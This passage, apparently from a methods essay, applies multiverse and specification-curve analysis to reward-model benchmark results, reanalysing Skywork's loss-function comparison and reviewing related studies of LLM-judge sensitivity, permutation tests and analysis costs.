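| Margin MSE | Pulls every lead towards a set margin | 92.3 | 93.9 | 57% |
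| Cross-entropy | Classifies each answer separately as chosen or rejected | 87.6 | 90.9 | 25% |

The standard loss ranks first by sections, third by pairs and sixth by mean win rate. It does not have the best score in any single section. Its first place comes from Chat, where it scores 95.8, compared with 94.3 for both the temperature version and focal loss. This 1.5-point difference is about five of the 358 Chat pairs.

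Against the temperature version, the gaps are +1.5 in Chat, −0.3 in Chat Hard, −0.7 in Safety and −0.2 in Reasoning:

$$\text{sections equal: } \frac{1.5-0.3-0.7-0.2}{4} \approx +0.08$$

$$\text{pairs equal: } \frac{358 \times 1.5 - 456 \times 0.3 - 740 \times 0.7 - 1431 \times 0.2}{2985} \approx -0.14$$

One Chat pair changes the section average by 0.07 points, so the lead amounts to roughly one pair. The lead holds only if Chat has more than 21% of the weight, which it does when sections count equally (25%) but not when pairs do (12%).

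The lead by pairs isn't secure either. Because of how the Reasoning score combines code and mathematics, the order would flip back if the standard loss's margin over its rival were 1.5 points higher on code than on mathematics. The published scores don't report code and mathematics separately.

A fuller check leaves out each section in turn under both weightings. Listed from highest to lowest, the results form a small specification curve.

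| Weighting | Section left out | Standard loss minus temperature version |
|---|---|---|
| Sections equal | Safety | +0.33 |
| Sections equal | Chat Hard | +0.20 |
| Sections equal | Reasoning | +0.17 |
| Sections equal | None | +0.08 |
| Pairs equal | Safety | +0.05 |
| Pairs equal | Reasoning | −0.08 |
| Pairs equal | Chat Hard | −0.11 |
| Pairs equal | None | −0.14 |
| Pairs equal | Chat | −0.36 |
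| Sections equal | Chat | −0.40 |

Each loss wins five times, and no gap is larger than 0.4 points. The section scores are rounded to one decimal, so the smallest gaps could have either sign. Every gap is smaller than the 0.6 points by which the Skywork team's later models differed when trained on interchangeable data.

There is also little reason to expect a real difference between these two. If a reward model multiplies all its scores by the temperature, its loss is exactly what it was without a temperature, and its rankings stay the same. The temperature can affect training, but it doesn't change which rankings give the lowest loss.

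The word "consistently" is therefore too strong. The results do support the weaker conclusion that no alternative clearly improves on the simplest loss. Cross-entropy also comes last on all three measures, despite having the best Safety score.

### What multiverse analyses have found in machine learning

Bell and colleagues applied the method to two disputes about training image classifiers. One was whether Adam, a popular training algorithm, does worse than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better at low ones. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between them, so researchers who had each tested one learning rate could honestly have reached opposite conclusions.

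The other dispute was whether models trained on large batches of examples do worse on new data. Across three model designs and two datasets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and the analysis found no consistent penalty for large batches. However, it excluded 124 of its 224 training runs because they did not reach 99% accuracy on the training data. That cutoff was also a choice, and the analysis did not vary it.

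Evaluation choices can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and scored the fairness of each in 28 ways. Each score was the largest difference in error rates between racial groups, from 0 (no difference) to 1. For 95% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9.

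That figure shows how much a dishonest developer could distort the result, but it overstates the uncertainty in a careful evaluation. Some of the 28 evaluations leave out small racial groups, which the researchers strongly discourage, and others cover only one city. Some groups are also so small that a few predictions can change their error rates substantially.

Studies of language model judges are closer to reward modelling. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare 500 fixed pairs of answers from two models under eight sets of instructions. On a scale where 50 means a draw, GPT-4.1 mini, one of the two models, scored between 53.0 and 53.9 when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and between 49.4 and 49.9 when it gave only a verdict. Leaving out the reasoning reduced a modest lead to a near draw, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

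Many verdicts can also change while the total score barely moves. Criteria that put accuracy first moved the score by half a point but changed the outcome on 27% of prompts. Most of that was noise, since 21% changed when Yorke reran the default instructions. If a judge varies from run to run, a multiverse analysis needs such repeats to separate the effect of the instructions from differences that would have appeared anyway.

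Rankings tend to be steadier than scores. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, judged six models' answers to harmful requests with twelve versions of a judge prompt. The measured rate of harmful answers shifted by up to 24.2 points. But the average rank agreement was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings, so on average fewer than one of the fifteen pairs of models swapped places. The ranking in *BankerToolBench (2026)*, a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, also stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the weights of the scoring criteria.

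Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that prompts and rating scales rarely affected judges' classification accuracy, which averaged 96.5%. They did affect leniency, which fell by 28.9 points with more detailed prompts. Switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Most large gaps between reward models compared under one setup should survive a change of setup, but small gaps are less likely to. In Yorke's three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

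### Indefensible options can dilute the result

Adding poor options to a multiverse can make a solid gain look fragile, a danger Del Giudice and Gangestad warned about. Suppose a new reward model leads by 2 points under four sound analyses. A critic adds twelve more in which both models receive input in a format they were never trained on, and the lead disappears in all twelve. The average gain over the sixteen analyses is 0.5 points and the median is zero, though the lead is still 2 points under the four sound ones.

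The remedy is to leave such options out. Steegen et al. agree that when one option is clearly the best, variation in results across the others is uninformative. Simonsohn et al. include only valid, non-redundant options, because ten near-copies of one analysis would count ten times.

Experts will still disagree about which borderline choices are defensible. A paper can help by reporting results separately for each choice, so that readers who reject one can ignore its results. They can't do this if the paper reports only an overall average or a count of wins.

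### Variants are not independent evidence

All the analyses in a multiverse use the same data, so a gain that appears in 90 of 90 analyses has not been independently confirmed 90 times. The ten results in the specification curve above, for example, come from only four measured differences.

Simonsohn and colleagues tested a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 analyses, 1,704 pointed in that direction. To see how surprising this was, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and repeated every analysis each time. About 16% of the shuffles produced a majority at least that lopsided. Only 37 of the original analyses were significant, and 85% of the shuffles produced at least as many significant results.

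They also reanalysed an experiment in which employers received fictitious job applications. In all 90 analyses, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks. This agreement was not significant by itself (p = 0.125), but 85 of the 90 analyses were individually significant, which almost never happened in shuffled data (p < 0.002).

For two reward models tested on the same pairs, the equivalent procedure has three steps:

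1. Compute the gain under every combination of choices and take the median.
2. For each prompt, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' results, and use the same swaps in every analysis. Then recompute the median.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the median is at least as far from zero as the real one.

This compares two checkpoints. To compare recipes, researchers need to shuffle the recipe labels among training runs instead. With three runs of each recipe, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 2/70 ≈ 0.03.

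### Retraining is costly

A team can test many of these choices without retraining. Once it has saved its reward models' scores for every test answer, it can try other section weights, tie rules and label sets in seconds. If papers published those scores, readers could do the same. The calculations above on Skywork's loss functions needed only a table of section averages.

Seeds, training data and learning rates do require new runs. Combining two loss functions with four learning rates, three datasets and three seeds takes 72 runs. Malik and colleagues report 64 GPU hours for one epoch of an 8B model, so 72 runs at one epoch each would take about 4,600 GPU hours. A team can reduce this by running a random sample of the combinations. Simson and colleagues found that 1% of their grid identified the most important choices almost perfectly, though it ranked the minor ones poorly. That 1% was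 still about 600 models, and training that many 8B reward models would take about 39,000 GPU hours.

Bell and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that predicts the results of untried combinations and used it to pick the next runs. Their whole project took 1,138 GPU hours and cost roughly $775. They also point out that teams already do many of these runs by trial and error, so reporting the discarded ones adds almost no cost.

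### Researchers can choose the options to please

A team can influence the outcome by choosing which options to include. Suppose the options are the two weightings and whether to leave out Chat, which a team might justify by calling it too easy. Skywork's standard loss then beats the temperature version in only one of four analyses. If the team considers leaving out Safety instead, the standard loss wins in three of four. A paper could present either set as a robustness check.

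Symmetrical rules make this harder. For example, leaving out each section in turn spares the team from deciding which section is dispensable, and here it gives an even split. Taking the options from earlier publications, as Steegen et al. did, also limits the team's freedom. The aggregation rule should be chosen with the same care. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark? (2026)* finds that ranking by mean win rate makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate, because a model has to improve on more tasks to move up. But under this rule, a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20.

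Researchers can also preregister the whole set of defensible choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible (2026)* preregistered a multiverse analysis of text classification and found that models failed to produce usable output far more often than the published literature suggests. The plan needs to specify how to score such failures, since dropping them would favour a model that fails on hard items.

AI agents can now propose and run the alternative analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree (2026)* used them to reanalyse published papers and drew specification curves for ten of them, dividing each estimate by the published one. An agent with no stake in the result may list options that the original team would rather omit. But *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset (2026)* cautions that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data, and that someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable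 analysis. It also found that the framing of a request influences their conclusions, so a team that uses agents should publish the instructions it gave them.
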